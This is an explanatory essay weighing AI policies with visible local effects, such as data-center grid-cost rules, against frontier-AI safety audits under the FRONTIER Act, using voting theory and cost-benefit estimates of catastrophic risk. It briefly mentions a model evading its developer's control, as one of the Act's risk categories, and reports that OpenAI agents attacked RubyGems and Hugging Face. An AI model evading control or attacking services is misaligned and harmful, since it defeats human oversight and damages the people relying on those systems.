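# Judging AI Policy by Its Effects on Constituents: Local Benefits, Catastrophic Risk and Democratic Accountability

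## What it means to judge AI policy by its effects on constituents

Elected officials who vote on artificial intelligence have to decide what serves the people they represent. One common view is that a good AI policy brings benefits those people can see in their wages, power bills, children's schooling and towns. Another is that the most important AI policies prevent disasters, and voters can't see a disaster that never happens. The disagreement affects which bills legislators write, what they trade away for them and how they explain their votes. It became a practical matter in the United States in 2025 and 2026, when lawmakers had bills of both kinds before them.

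An official's constituents are all the people the official represents, whether or not they voted for that official. They include children and people who campaigned for an opponent.

### Two proposals on one desk

Suppose a member of Congress has to take a position on two proposals. The first would make data centers, the buildings full of computers that train or run AI models, pay for the grid equipment they need. A large data center can draw 100 megawatts, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. To serve it, the local utility may have to build substations, transmission lines or even a power plant, and all its customers can end up paying for them through their rates. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the committee text of the Ratepayer Protection Act, contains a standard of this kind. Under it, any new data center of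 100 megawatts or more would cover the full added cost of the upgrades it needs, even if it later breaks its contract and leaves, and would put up money or guarantees before the utility starts building.

The other proposal would make developers of frontier AI submit to outside safety audits. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI when OpenAI released it in 2023 but is now far behind. A statute needs a more precise definition, so the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, defines frontier models as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer of such a model with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire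 an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following the plan. The largest developers would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organization, with access to unredacted records at any time, to assess whether their precautions were good enough.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison fits the annual audit well, since that audit checks what a company did against what it wrote down. It is weaker for the verification organization, which has to judge how much danger is acceptable without any settled practice to follow.

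Catastrophic risk usually means the chance of an event that kills or disempowers very large numbers of people. One example is the chance that a model helps a small group make and release a virus deadlier than any natural one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a much lower bar. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Serious injuries to 51 people, the scale of a bad train crash, would meet the casualty threshold. Some arguments about catastrophe apply only to events thousands or millions of times larger, so it matters which meaning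 a speaker intends.

A household can see its stake in the grid-cost rule because it gets a monthly power bill, with a dollar figure that politicians can talk about. In a press release from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026), the rule's sponsor, Gabe Evans of Colorado, said that the companies creating the demand should pay for the infrastructure, "not Colorado families, farmers, seniors, and small businesses." The audit rule doesn't show up on a monthly bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, promised "transparency, independent evaluation, and timely reporting of serious safety incidents," all of which take place among companies, auditors and government offices. A household will notice nothing if the audits work, or if they are useless but the danger was never real.

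The contrast is one of degree, though. The grid-cost rule is also preventive, so a household sees its actual bill but never the larger one it would have received without the rule. If fuel prices jump in the year the rule takes effect, the bill goes up even though the rule is working. Still, the household can track its costs through its bill and perhaps compare that bill with a relative's in a state without the rule. For a catastrophe that would hit everyone at once, people have no similar measure to track and no unprotected group to compare themselves with.

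### Three standards in one phrase

An official who says a policy is "good for my constituents" could be judging it by at least three standards, and the two proposals score differently on each.

To apply the visible-effects test is to judge a policy by the changes constituents can notice in their own lives, usually before the next election. In retrospective voting, people reward or punish officials for results they have already experienced, as when someone votes against a governor after a winter of blackouts without having read either candidate's energy plan. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters relative to other issues, regardless of their position on it. A voter may favor strict AI audits and still choose between candidates on the price of groceries. An official who expects retrospective voting and thinks AI safety has low salience therefore has a reason to apply the visible-effects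 test, whatever that official privately believes about the risk.

The grid-cost rule does well on this test and the audit rule does badly. An advantage of the test is that constituents can check the result themselves, without relying on an expert. But they can notice a change without knowing what caused it, as the fuel-price case shows.

Under the interests test, one judges a policy by what it does for constituents whether or not they notice, including changes in their risk of death. This takes an estimate. Some invented numbers show how it would go. An average House district has about 760,000 people. Suppose that a year of audits lowers the chance of an AI-caused disaster by 1 in 10,000, and that the disaster would kill 1 person in 100 everywhere. The expected number of deaths avoided in the district that year is then

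760,000 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 0.76.

Nobody in the district could notice that three-quarters of a death had been prevented, yet a highway improvement with the same expected effect would count as a respectable local benefit. If the audits lower the chance by only 1 in a million, the benefit shrinks to less than one life per century and no longer looks like much. The interests test therefore favors the audit rule only if the risk is large enough and audits actually reduce it, and the second condition is as uncertain as the first. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists the advantages of outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. It adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain "notoriously difficult" to construct, and that experts agree little about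 which risks are key.

The FRONTIER Act involves a similar weighing. Under its definition, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. The definition does not depend on whether anyone can see the result.

The grid-cost rule does less well on the interests test than on the visible-effects test. If it spared each of 300,000 households $4 a month, the district would save $14.4 million a year, which is worth having. But the federal version would only require state regulators to consider the standard and decide within two years, and they could reject it. It would also exempt utilities in states that already have something comparable. In the same release from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio noted that Ohio already has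 special rates for data centers. A member from Ohio could therefore vote for a bill on a highly visible subject even if the bill changed very little for households at home.

The informed-approval test asks whether constituents would endorse a policy after learning the relevant facts and arguments. An official might approximate this by choosing a hundred residents at random, giving them a weekend of briefings from both sides, and asking whether they approve. An ordinary poll is no substitute, because few respondents will have read either bill. Nor is the interests test, because informed people can reject a policy that would benefit them if they think it unfair or distrust whoever will run it, and they can accept one that leaves them worse off in some way.

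We can only guess how the two proposals would fare. Residents who learned that the federal grid-cost bill leaves the decision to the states might back the principle but call the bill too weak, and some might want no data center nearby, whoever paid for the wires. Their view of audits is harder to guess. They would hear what sort of event the audits are meant to prevent, that only a handful of very rich companies would bear the direct cost, and that auditors do not yet have dependable tools. They would also hear that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding audit duties of their own, a provision aimed at laws such as California's. This provision divides people who agree about nearly everything else. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and a long list of other organizations asked for mandatory independent audits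 and for states to keep the right to go further than Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require much of the auditing they asked for but prevent states from going further on audits, so a well-informed Californian could consistently want audits and oppose the bill.

The old distinction between delegates and trustees in the theory of representation helps explain which test an official will use. A delegate does what constituents ask, and so votes for the grid-cost rule if their letters favor it ten to one, even while suspecting that it will achieve nothing. A trustee uses independent judgment on constituents' behalf, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would, and so might vote for AI audits that nobody in the district had requested. The interests test comes naturally to a trustee, but a delegate can also look beyond visible local benefits. If constituents ask for protection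 against an AI catastrophe, a faithful delegate tries to provide it.

The informed-approval test falls somewhere between the two roles. It gives constituents the last word, but assumes they have time and information that most of them lack. Its weakness is that an official who never convenes the hundred residents can imagine them approving of almost anything.

### "Local against long-term"

The effects of AI policy differ in how soon they occur, whether they fall on one place or many, and how certain they are. People often combine these distinctions by describing the dispute as one between local and long-term concerns. "Local" suggests near, concentrated and certain, while "long-term" suggests distant, spread out and speculative, but many effects fit neither description.

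Both proposals provide examples. The grid-cost standard includes protection for customers who would otherwise have to pay for a data center's substation if the data center closed early. That loss might come in ten years or never, but it would fall on the customers of one utility. An AI-assisted attack that injured 60 people at a single chemical plant would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and it could happen next year in one member's district. A hiring program that screens out qualified applicants causes harm that is present and documentable but has no particular location.

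The confusion about time is probably the most harmful. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) observe in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that "long term" is likely inaccurate as a label for worries about losing control of AI, because such problems may cause significant harm within the next decade, if they have not done so already. They also object to "near term" as a label for bias and inequality, which will be around for the foreseeable future. A catastrophe that some experts expect within years would kill people who are constituents today. An official can therefore care about it and vote for audits while rejecting longtermism, the view that the welfare or existence of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

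Mixing up time and probability also leads people to answer arguments their opponents didn't make. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued against the existential threat from superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that the stakes would be enormous whenever such systems came, and had never said they were coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone break the near/long-term contrast into four dimensions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, and how distant, how certain and how extreme its impacts are.

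Their list leaves out geography, which is reasonable because they were sorting research projects. A list for elected officials needs to include it, because voters are grouped by district. A House member who spends a year on an audit bill protects the other 434 districts as much as the one whose voters decide whether to reelect that member.

Many researchers also reject the idea that people who worry about AI divide into two camps, one concerned with present harms and the other with future catastrophe. Their own literature does show a division. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword into AI safety, AI ethics or a mixture, and found that 83 percent of collaborations joined authors of the same type. But in the same data, 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had work that matched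 both fields' keywords, which is more overlap than one would expect if the two groups were hostile to each other. Roytburg and Miller call the two perspectives complementary.

The two fields seem to ignore each other more often than they argue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score papers from a collection of 3,555 on how far they engaged with the other field. It rated about 95 percent as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly confrontational. The 95 percent figure somewhat overstates the neglect, because a paper on bias in face recognition may have no reason to mention runaway AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor joint work on problems that both fields already study, such as opaque systems and weak governance, while keeping the remaining disagreements in the open. The two sides may agree on policy more than their public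 argument suggests. Bristow and colleagues note that people on both sides want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals.

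## The case for testing AI policy by what it does in people's lives

People who want officials to judge AI policy by its effects on constituents have four main arguments. Voters can hold officials accountable only for results they can observe. Residents know their own bills, jobs and schools better than experts do. The people a policy burdens should be able to judge it. And a claim of danger that nobody can check can be used to justify almost any policy, including one that suits the companies making the claim. These are good reasons to care about what AI does to constituents, but they don't show that officials should disregard effects constituents can't see, and many people who make these arguments don't claim that they should.

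Some of them accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to frameworks that treat extinction as categorically more important than present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already argued along these lines in the magazine Noema, after the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence declaration in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Their reply, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, said that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was "not an impossibility" and deserved some research, but did not belong among the world's top priorities, given how many other problems compete for governments' attention.

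### Voters can punish only what they notice

The accountability argument comes from political science. V. O. Key's *The Responsible Electorate* (1966) defends American voters against the charge that habit and advertising decide their votes. Key used polls from the presidential elections of 1936 to 1960 to compare how people said they had voted in the previous election with how they planned to vote in the next, and examined the opinions of those who had switched parties. The switchers tended to move toward the party whose policies and performance they approved of. Key concluded that the electorate mainly judges what a government has already done.

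Morris Fiorina argued in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) that citizens can judge an administration's economic policy without understanding it, because they know what life was like under it. Each voter keeps a running tally of how things went under each party, and Fiorina thought that much of party loyalty is this tally. Similarly, a parent who can't assess an AI auditing standard can still hold officials responsible for a power bill. Officials expect to be judged this way, which gives them a reason to act well beforehand.

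Something like this happened in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. In 2025 John McAuliff campaigned hard against building more of them and won a seat in the state's House of Delegates, in a district that had voted for Donald Trump the year before (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The next summer, Cheuk and Davidson (2026) reported in *Virginia girds for data center-focused House races* that voters and advocacy groups had pushed congressional candidates to champion bills on data center development.

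Elections are an imprecise way to judge AI policy, though. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call the backlash against data centers a crucial element in the Democratic victories of November 2026. The newsletter Moveable Feed's *The AI Boom Meets Its Political Limit* (2026) argues more cautiously that data centers weren't the central issue in most places, and that voters chose candidates who had connected them to utility bills, water and land. Residents can also see a data center near them and still disagree about who is to blame for it. When Democratic challengers in two Virginia districts attacked the Republican incumbents over data centers, Yancey (2026), in *Perriello, Macy hit McGuire, Cline on data centers*, thought the charges needed a fact-check.

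This argument comes closest of the four to showing that unseen effects shouldn't count. If officials could answer every complaint by pointing to disasters that didn't happen, voters would lose their main means of control. So voters might sensibly refuse to give credit for effects they can't see.

But that is a rule for rewarding officials, and it doesn't determine which policies are good. A manager who pays only for recorded sales will get a sales force that neglects everything else. Likewise, if voters reward only lower bills, a member of Congress with ten weeks of staff time has a reason to spend all ten on lowering bills, even if one week on AI audits would do more for the district. Research on disaster spending suggests that voters do undervalue prevention. The method also depends on failures small enough to learn from. Voters can remove a governor after a blackout, and the next governor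 will take note, but removing an official after a catastrophe has killed much of the electorate doesn't help those who died.

A conservative version of the argument has the same gap. Townhall (2024) ran a column against giving federal agencies broad power over AI, because lobbyists or ideologues could steer agency policy out of Congress's reach. The column quoted James Madison's remark in *Federalist* No. 51 that dependence on the people is "the primary control on the government." Madison added in the same sentence that experience has taught the need for "auxiliary precautions" too. He had the separation of powers in mind, not anything like AI auditing, but he plainly didn't think elections were enough by themselves.

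### The person wearing the shoe

The philosopher John Dewey gave the classic statement of the knowledge argument in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it.

In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026), Tom Perriello, a former Democratic congressman who ran for his old Virginia seat in 2026, writes that he had spent years looking for excuses to talk about AI but decided not to raise it for the first few months of the race. He planned to build trust first by talking about groceries, health care, rent and childcare. In the first week, voters asked about AI at every event. By October he was holding town halls on data centers across the district. *Can Tom Perriello Win Back His Old Seat, 18 Years Later?* (Baratta, 2026) describes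 one that Baratta attended in a library with about a dozen residents.

The story is good evidence that a politician who had followed AI for years, and had a strong incentive to read voters correctly, misjudged what they already wanted to discuss. It doesn't show how many voters would rank AI above rent. Questions at campaign events can't measure that, and a dozen people who go to a candidate's meeting on data centers aren't a representative sample of the district.

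Perriello's comparison with NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement among the United States, Canada and Mexico, shows the argument's strength and its limits. Most economists expected small gains for the country as a whole. Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren later found, in *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (2016), that the agreement had sharply slowed wage growth for blue-collar workers in the most exposed industries and places. Workers in those places would almost certainly have noticed losses that a national average would hide. But they had less evidence about the cause, because it took census data and careful statistics to separate NAFTA's effect from everything else that was happening to factory towns.

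*A.I. is the New NAFTA*, from the newsletter Reframing America, concludes from Democratic campaigns of 2016 and 2024 that it's unwise for candidates to tell people they are wrong about what is happening in their own lives. That's sound advice for winning votes, but it doesn't cover things that aren't happening in anyone's life yet.

AlgorithmWatch also values local knowledge, but much of what its researchers look for is invisible to residents. Loi and colleagues mention a study of AI models' safeguards against election misinformation in German regional elections and a Swiss national one. The safeguards didn't effectively recognize and protect regional candidates. A developer in California who tested them on famous politicians could easily miss this, and so could a voter in Saxony who asked a chatbot about the candidates and got a fluent, wrong answer. AlgorithmWatch also investigates algorithmic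 discrimination, where a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Most of these harms would score close to zero on the visible-effects test, even though they count on the interests test.

The knowledge argument gives officials a strong reason to believe constituents about what they are going through, but no reason to ignore a risk that constituents haven't experienced. Residents' silence about whether a model can help design a virus, for example, isn't evidence either way. To conclude that officials can ignore that risk, one would also have to assume that experts know nothing about it.

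### A say for those who pay

The argument from legitimacy is that residents who have to live with a data center's noise and its effect on power bills have a claim to judge the deal, even if an economist could judge it more accurately.

In American AI politics, this argument mostly comes up over preemption, the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One attempt would have barred states and localities from regulating AI models and systems for ten years. The Senate removed it from a budget bill on July 1, 2025. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but notes that the pressure to centralize remains. President Trump later issued an order against state AI laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the order as a challenge to the will of voters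 in states as different as California and South Dakota. The Nation complains that citizens are "locked out of the decision-making process." *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* (AI Now Institute) asks governments to make technology companies answerable to the communities their products affect, particularly poor and working-class ones.

This is a powerful objection to shutting people out, but it concerns who gets a say and doesn't limit what they may consider. People who live downwind of a chemical plant have a claim to be heard before anything leaks. By the same principle, if frontier AI puts people at risk of death, they should be able to judge that risk, whichever district they live in. Telling residents to consider only their power bills would take part of the decision away from them. The argument from legitimacy therefore most naturally supports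 the informed-approval test.

The principle is harder to apply when harm can spread beyond the place where a decision is made. Most of the noise from a data center stays in one county, so it's reasonable for that county to decide where the building goes. But a dangerous model trained inside it could hurt people anywhere, and nearly all of them lack a vote in that county. The claim of those who could be harmed is then a reason for national or even international rules, which is a problem for opponents of preemption. They can respond that Congress could set minimum standards and leave states free to go further, as ARI and its co-signers asked the Senate to do.

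### Dangers nobody can check

The capture objection became sharper in September 2026. A former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade," and a senior employee of the company, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down and suggested letting the biggest companies coordinate the slowdown. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) described the result as "mass panic," a terrible setting for making policy. They suspected that the real motive was financial, because Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so quickly, and they called the proposed coordination "cartelization." In a companion piece, *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, Dayen (2026) argued that slowing down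 was in the labs' financial interest.

Antitrust law helps explain the suspicion. Competitors normally may not agree to hold back production, because they could use the agreement to keep prices up and costs down at their customers' expense. A joint slowdown of AI development is also an agreement to hold back. Companies might want one because they sincerely feared a catastrophe, or because they had spent too much on computing and wanted a rest without losing ground to rivals, and outsiders could not tell which. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point from the right. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson, speaking in a personal capacity, said companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry" to protect their position. According to Law360's *Trump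 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption.

Critics say this is worse than ordinary lobbying because nobody can test the warning. Cooper (2026), in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, complains that the AI safety literature relies on hypothetical futures that can't be given realistic probabilities. Richards and colleagues had explained in Noema why that matters by comparing the argument to Pascal's wager. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity. A one in ten chance is then no more urgent than a one in a trillion chance, so evidence about the probability makes no difference. The same argument can also be used for opposite policies. Licensing that shuts small competitors out of AI might lower the risk slightly,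 and so might breaking up the large companies, so supporters of either policy could claim that it has infinite value.

Finite numbers avoid that absurdity, but the estimates can still vary widely. In the invented House district, audits saved most of a life each year or less than one a century, depending on how much one assumed they lowered the chance of disaster. There is no agreed way to choose between such figures, so whoever supplies the probability largely decides the policy.

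Loi and colleagues trace this problem to where the numbers come from. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe rest on experts' personal judgment rather than on repeated trials, as with a coin toss. This is true, but the difference is one of degree. Engineers haven't watched thousands of nuclear meltdowns, but they estimate the chance of one by working through the ways that pumps, valves and operators fail. AI forecasters have far less of this kind of evidence, which is a reason to trust their figures less but not to put the probability at zero.

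Loi and colleagues themselves warn of a catastrophe that the forecasters neglect, in which human rights violations erode democracy, a weakened democracy can't coordinate, and civilization fails to meet some later threat. The worry is plausible, but voters couldn't observe that chain of events in their daily lives, so anyone who raises it accepts that unseen effects count.

The charge about motives also has limits. A vaccine maker profits from warning about an epidemic, but the warning may still be true. Motives are a reason to look for independent evidence and read the proposed policy closely, but they don't show whether the danger is real. Companies may also gain from playing a danger down. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google, but that is no reason to reject the essay. The industry is also divided over policy. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails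 toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund with $100 million, chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose RAISE Act sets AI safety standards, as its first target. An AI fund later spent millions to keep Bores out of Congress, according to The New Republic. If safety rules protected every large AI company from competition, the industry would be unlikely to spend money fighting them.

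One way to test a warning is to ask what the people making it would give up. Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that if safety advocates believe the catastrophic risks are genuine, they should accept some sacrifices from their preferred policies. An official could ask a company whether it would support a slowdown that the government designed and enforced, with no antitrust exemption. A yes wouldn't prove that the danger is real, but it would make the cartel explanation less likely.

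The capture argument works only against dangers that nobody can check, but the critics also tend to apply it to dangers that nobody in the district can see. A laboratory can find lead in water even though residents can't see it. Some AI dangers can already be checked too. Wimbish and Dayen themselves mention a report that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face, another software company. Such attacks leave records that an outsider can inspect, while an estimate that the risk of extinction is above 10 percent leaves nothing comparable.

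Richards and colleagues give an asteroid strike as an example of a danger that deserves little money. Astronomers have found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometer or more across, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next century. People can relax about large asteroids partly because governments paid for the search. The essay also argues that AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could cause extinction, such as the full automation of mining, shipping and chip-making, so humanity would get a warning. That is reassuring only if someone is watching the checkpoints and has the power to act when AI passes one. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, proposes that Congress rebuild the in-house technology expertise it lost in 1995, which would at least give members advisers who don't work for AI companies.

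Wimbish and Dayen's own alternative to panic is to use existing laws. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes Lina Khan taking the same position as head of the Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." This approach works well for fraud, discrimination and price-fixing, where a court can look at what happened and make somebody pay, but less well for harms too large to repair afterwards. Khan evidently wants more than existing laws. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI.

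### Jobs can sell a policy too

Anyone who worries that companies will use unverifiable claims to get the policies they want should scrutinize claims about local benefits just as closely. Virginia's House Bill 2094 concerned AI systems that affect decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, health care and education. Arguing against it, the Virginia Institute warned of devastating consequences for the state's data centers and cited a legislative study that credited them with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year in economic output. The jobs figure was local and concrete, but the study measured what data centers contribute. It would take a separate argument to show that a rule about screening job applicants would destroy any of that. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025.

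Developers also promise jobs to win tax breaks. A Moveable Feed summarizes the case made by critics of these deals, who say that data centers take generous public incentives and create fewer permanent jobs than the factories and offices they displace. When a county board votes on a subsidy, the jobs are only a forecast, usually from the company that wants the money. Residents can't see them yet, just as they can't see a disaster that an audit might prevent.

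But five years later, anyone can count how many people work in the building, and a careful county will have written the promised number into the contract, with repayment if the company falls short. An official who votes for AI audits can't get a similar guarantee, because nobody can count the disasters that didn't happen.

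## The case that catastrophic risk counts even when no one can see it locally

An official can still estimate how many lives a safety policy would save on average and compare that with its cost. Federal agencies already do this for highway guardrails and air pollution rules. The two main arguments for giving catastrophes the same attention differ in whose lives are counted.

The longtermist argument for preventing existential catastrophes is mostly about people who haven't been born. These catastrophes would destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by ending civilization for good. Longtermists argue that an enormous number of people could live in the future, that their lives would probably be good, and that it is better for more good lives to exist. On this view, the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all those future lives, which far outnumber the 8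 billion people who would die.

The other argument counts people alive now. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on prevention, even if future generations don't matter. Carl Shulman was an adviser to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford. Both sympathize with longtermism, but they think governments should mostly do without it.

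Their argument is the more useful one for an elected official, because it applies the interests test to the official's own constituents.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is about 100 million times the FRONTIER Act's casualty threshold. For its probability they rely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

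1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill at least five in nine. An average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is therefore about 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1 percent after allowing for people who will die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley note that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

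They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control work and research on AI safety. The items add up to $319.6 billion, of which about 94 percent would go to biological threats and $10 billion to AI safety and governance.

How much would the package lower the risk? Shulman and Thornley assume at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, or about one-eighteenth of the total. They can't prove this. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours in every way we know about, and suggest that in at least 1 in 1,000 of them the package would prevent a catastrophe that otherwise would have happened. For a US population of 330 million, the expected number of American lives saved is

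330,000,000 × 5/9 × 0.1% ≈ 181,500,

with a little rounding down.

Agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare lives with dollars. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with a group of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life. It isn't the price of saving a particular person, for whom people would usually pay much more.

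Shulman and Thornley use $7 million, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation gave for 2021. At that value 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also discount the benefits, since agencies count a benefit in the future as worth less than the same benefit today. They choose the highest standard rate, 7 percent a year, and suppose that the government pays every dollar up front while all the safety arrives ten years later:

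$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which alone exceeds the $400 billion cost.

Most of these choices count against the package. Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is that it would lower the risk by 0.5 points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

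However, the final calculation doesn't use the 17 percent figure, which only makes the 0.1-point cut in risk look plausible. The result depends on how much the package would lower the risk, and there is much less evidence for that than for vaccine costs or the value of a statistical life.

### One district's share

The same steps work for a congressional district of 760,000 people.

| | United States | One House district |
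|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 181,500 | about 420 |
| Discounted benefits | $646 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Benefits to people alive today | $517 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Cost, shared equally per person | $400 billion | $0.9 billion |

Each resident would pay about $1,200 over the decade for safety worth about $2,000. By this estimate, the package is better value for the district than many highway projects.

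The figure of 420 lives saved is an average. It is the right number for comparing policies, but nobody in the district should expect to see 420 people saved. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the package makes no difference to whether a global catastrophe happens. In the other case, it saves about 420,000 residents, more than half the district.

The package is mostly about pandemics, so an official deciding on AI policy needs to look at the AI item alone. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The district's share of the spending would be $23 million, which would be expected to save six or seven lives.

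Whether $10 billion could buy a cut of that size depends partly on how much risk there is to remove. Ord's 10 percent per century is about 1 percent per decade, so the money would have to eliminate only 1/680 of the decade's AI risk. If the risk is lower, the money would have to eliminate a larger share of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their reasons. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical group, mostly people with excellent records in general forecasting, put it at 0.12 percent. On the skeptics' figure, the $10 billion would have to eliminate about a tenth of the decade's AI risk, which is a lot to expect of a research program but not absurd.

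### If the estimates are ten times too high

If Ord's probabilities are all ten times too high and the package removes the same fraction of the smaller risk, it cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Its benefits fall to $65 billion, far less than its $400 billion cost. In the district, saving an expected 42 lives, valued at $150 million, would cost $920 million.

The $10 billion for AI may be worth spending even if the risk is much lower than Ord estimates. If it removed one-eighteenth of the AI risk, the same fraction that the whole package is supposed to remove from the combined risk, it would be worth about $370 billion on Ord's figures. On figures ten times lower, it would be worth $37 billion, still more than three times its cost. But Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the reduction comes from AI work, and nobody knows whether $10 billion can reduce AI risk by the same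 proportion as $300 billion reduces pandemic risk.

The pandemic measures have a better defense. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. This argument relies on a disaster that has already happened, and AI policy has no comparable event to draw on.

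A tenfold error is plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. That is between 0.4 and 2 percent per decade, a range that includes Ord's 1 percent. But the survey's threshold is much lower than 5 billion deaths. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, each American's risk would be between 3 and 14 times lower than the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's estimate. If it killed everyone, the risk could be more than three times higher than that part of their estimate.

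Ord's own estimate could also rise. It combines a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20 percent chance that existential catastrophe follows, which gives 10 percent. AI has since advanced faster than almost anyone expected, and if human-level AI is now close to certain to arrive by then, the same calculation gives about 20 percent.

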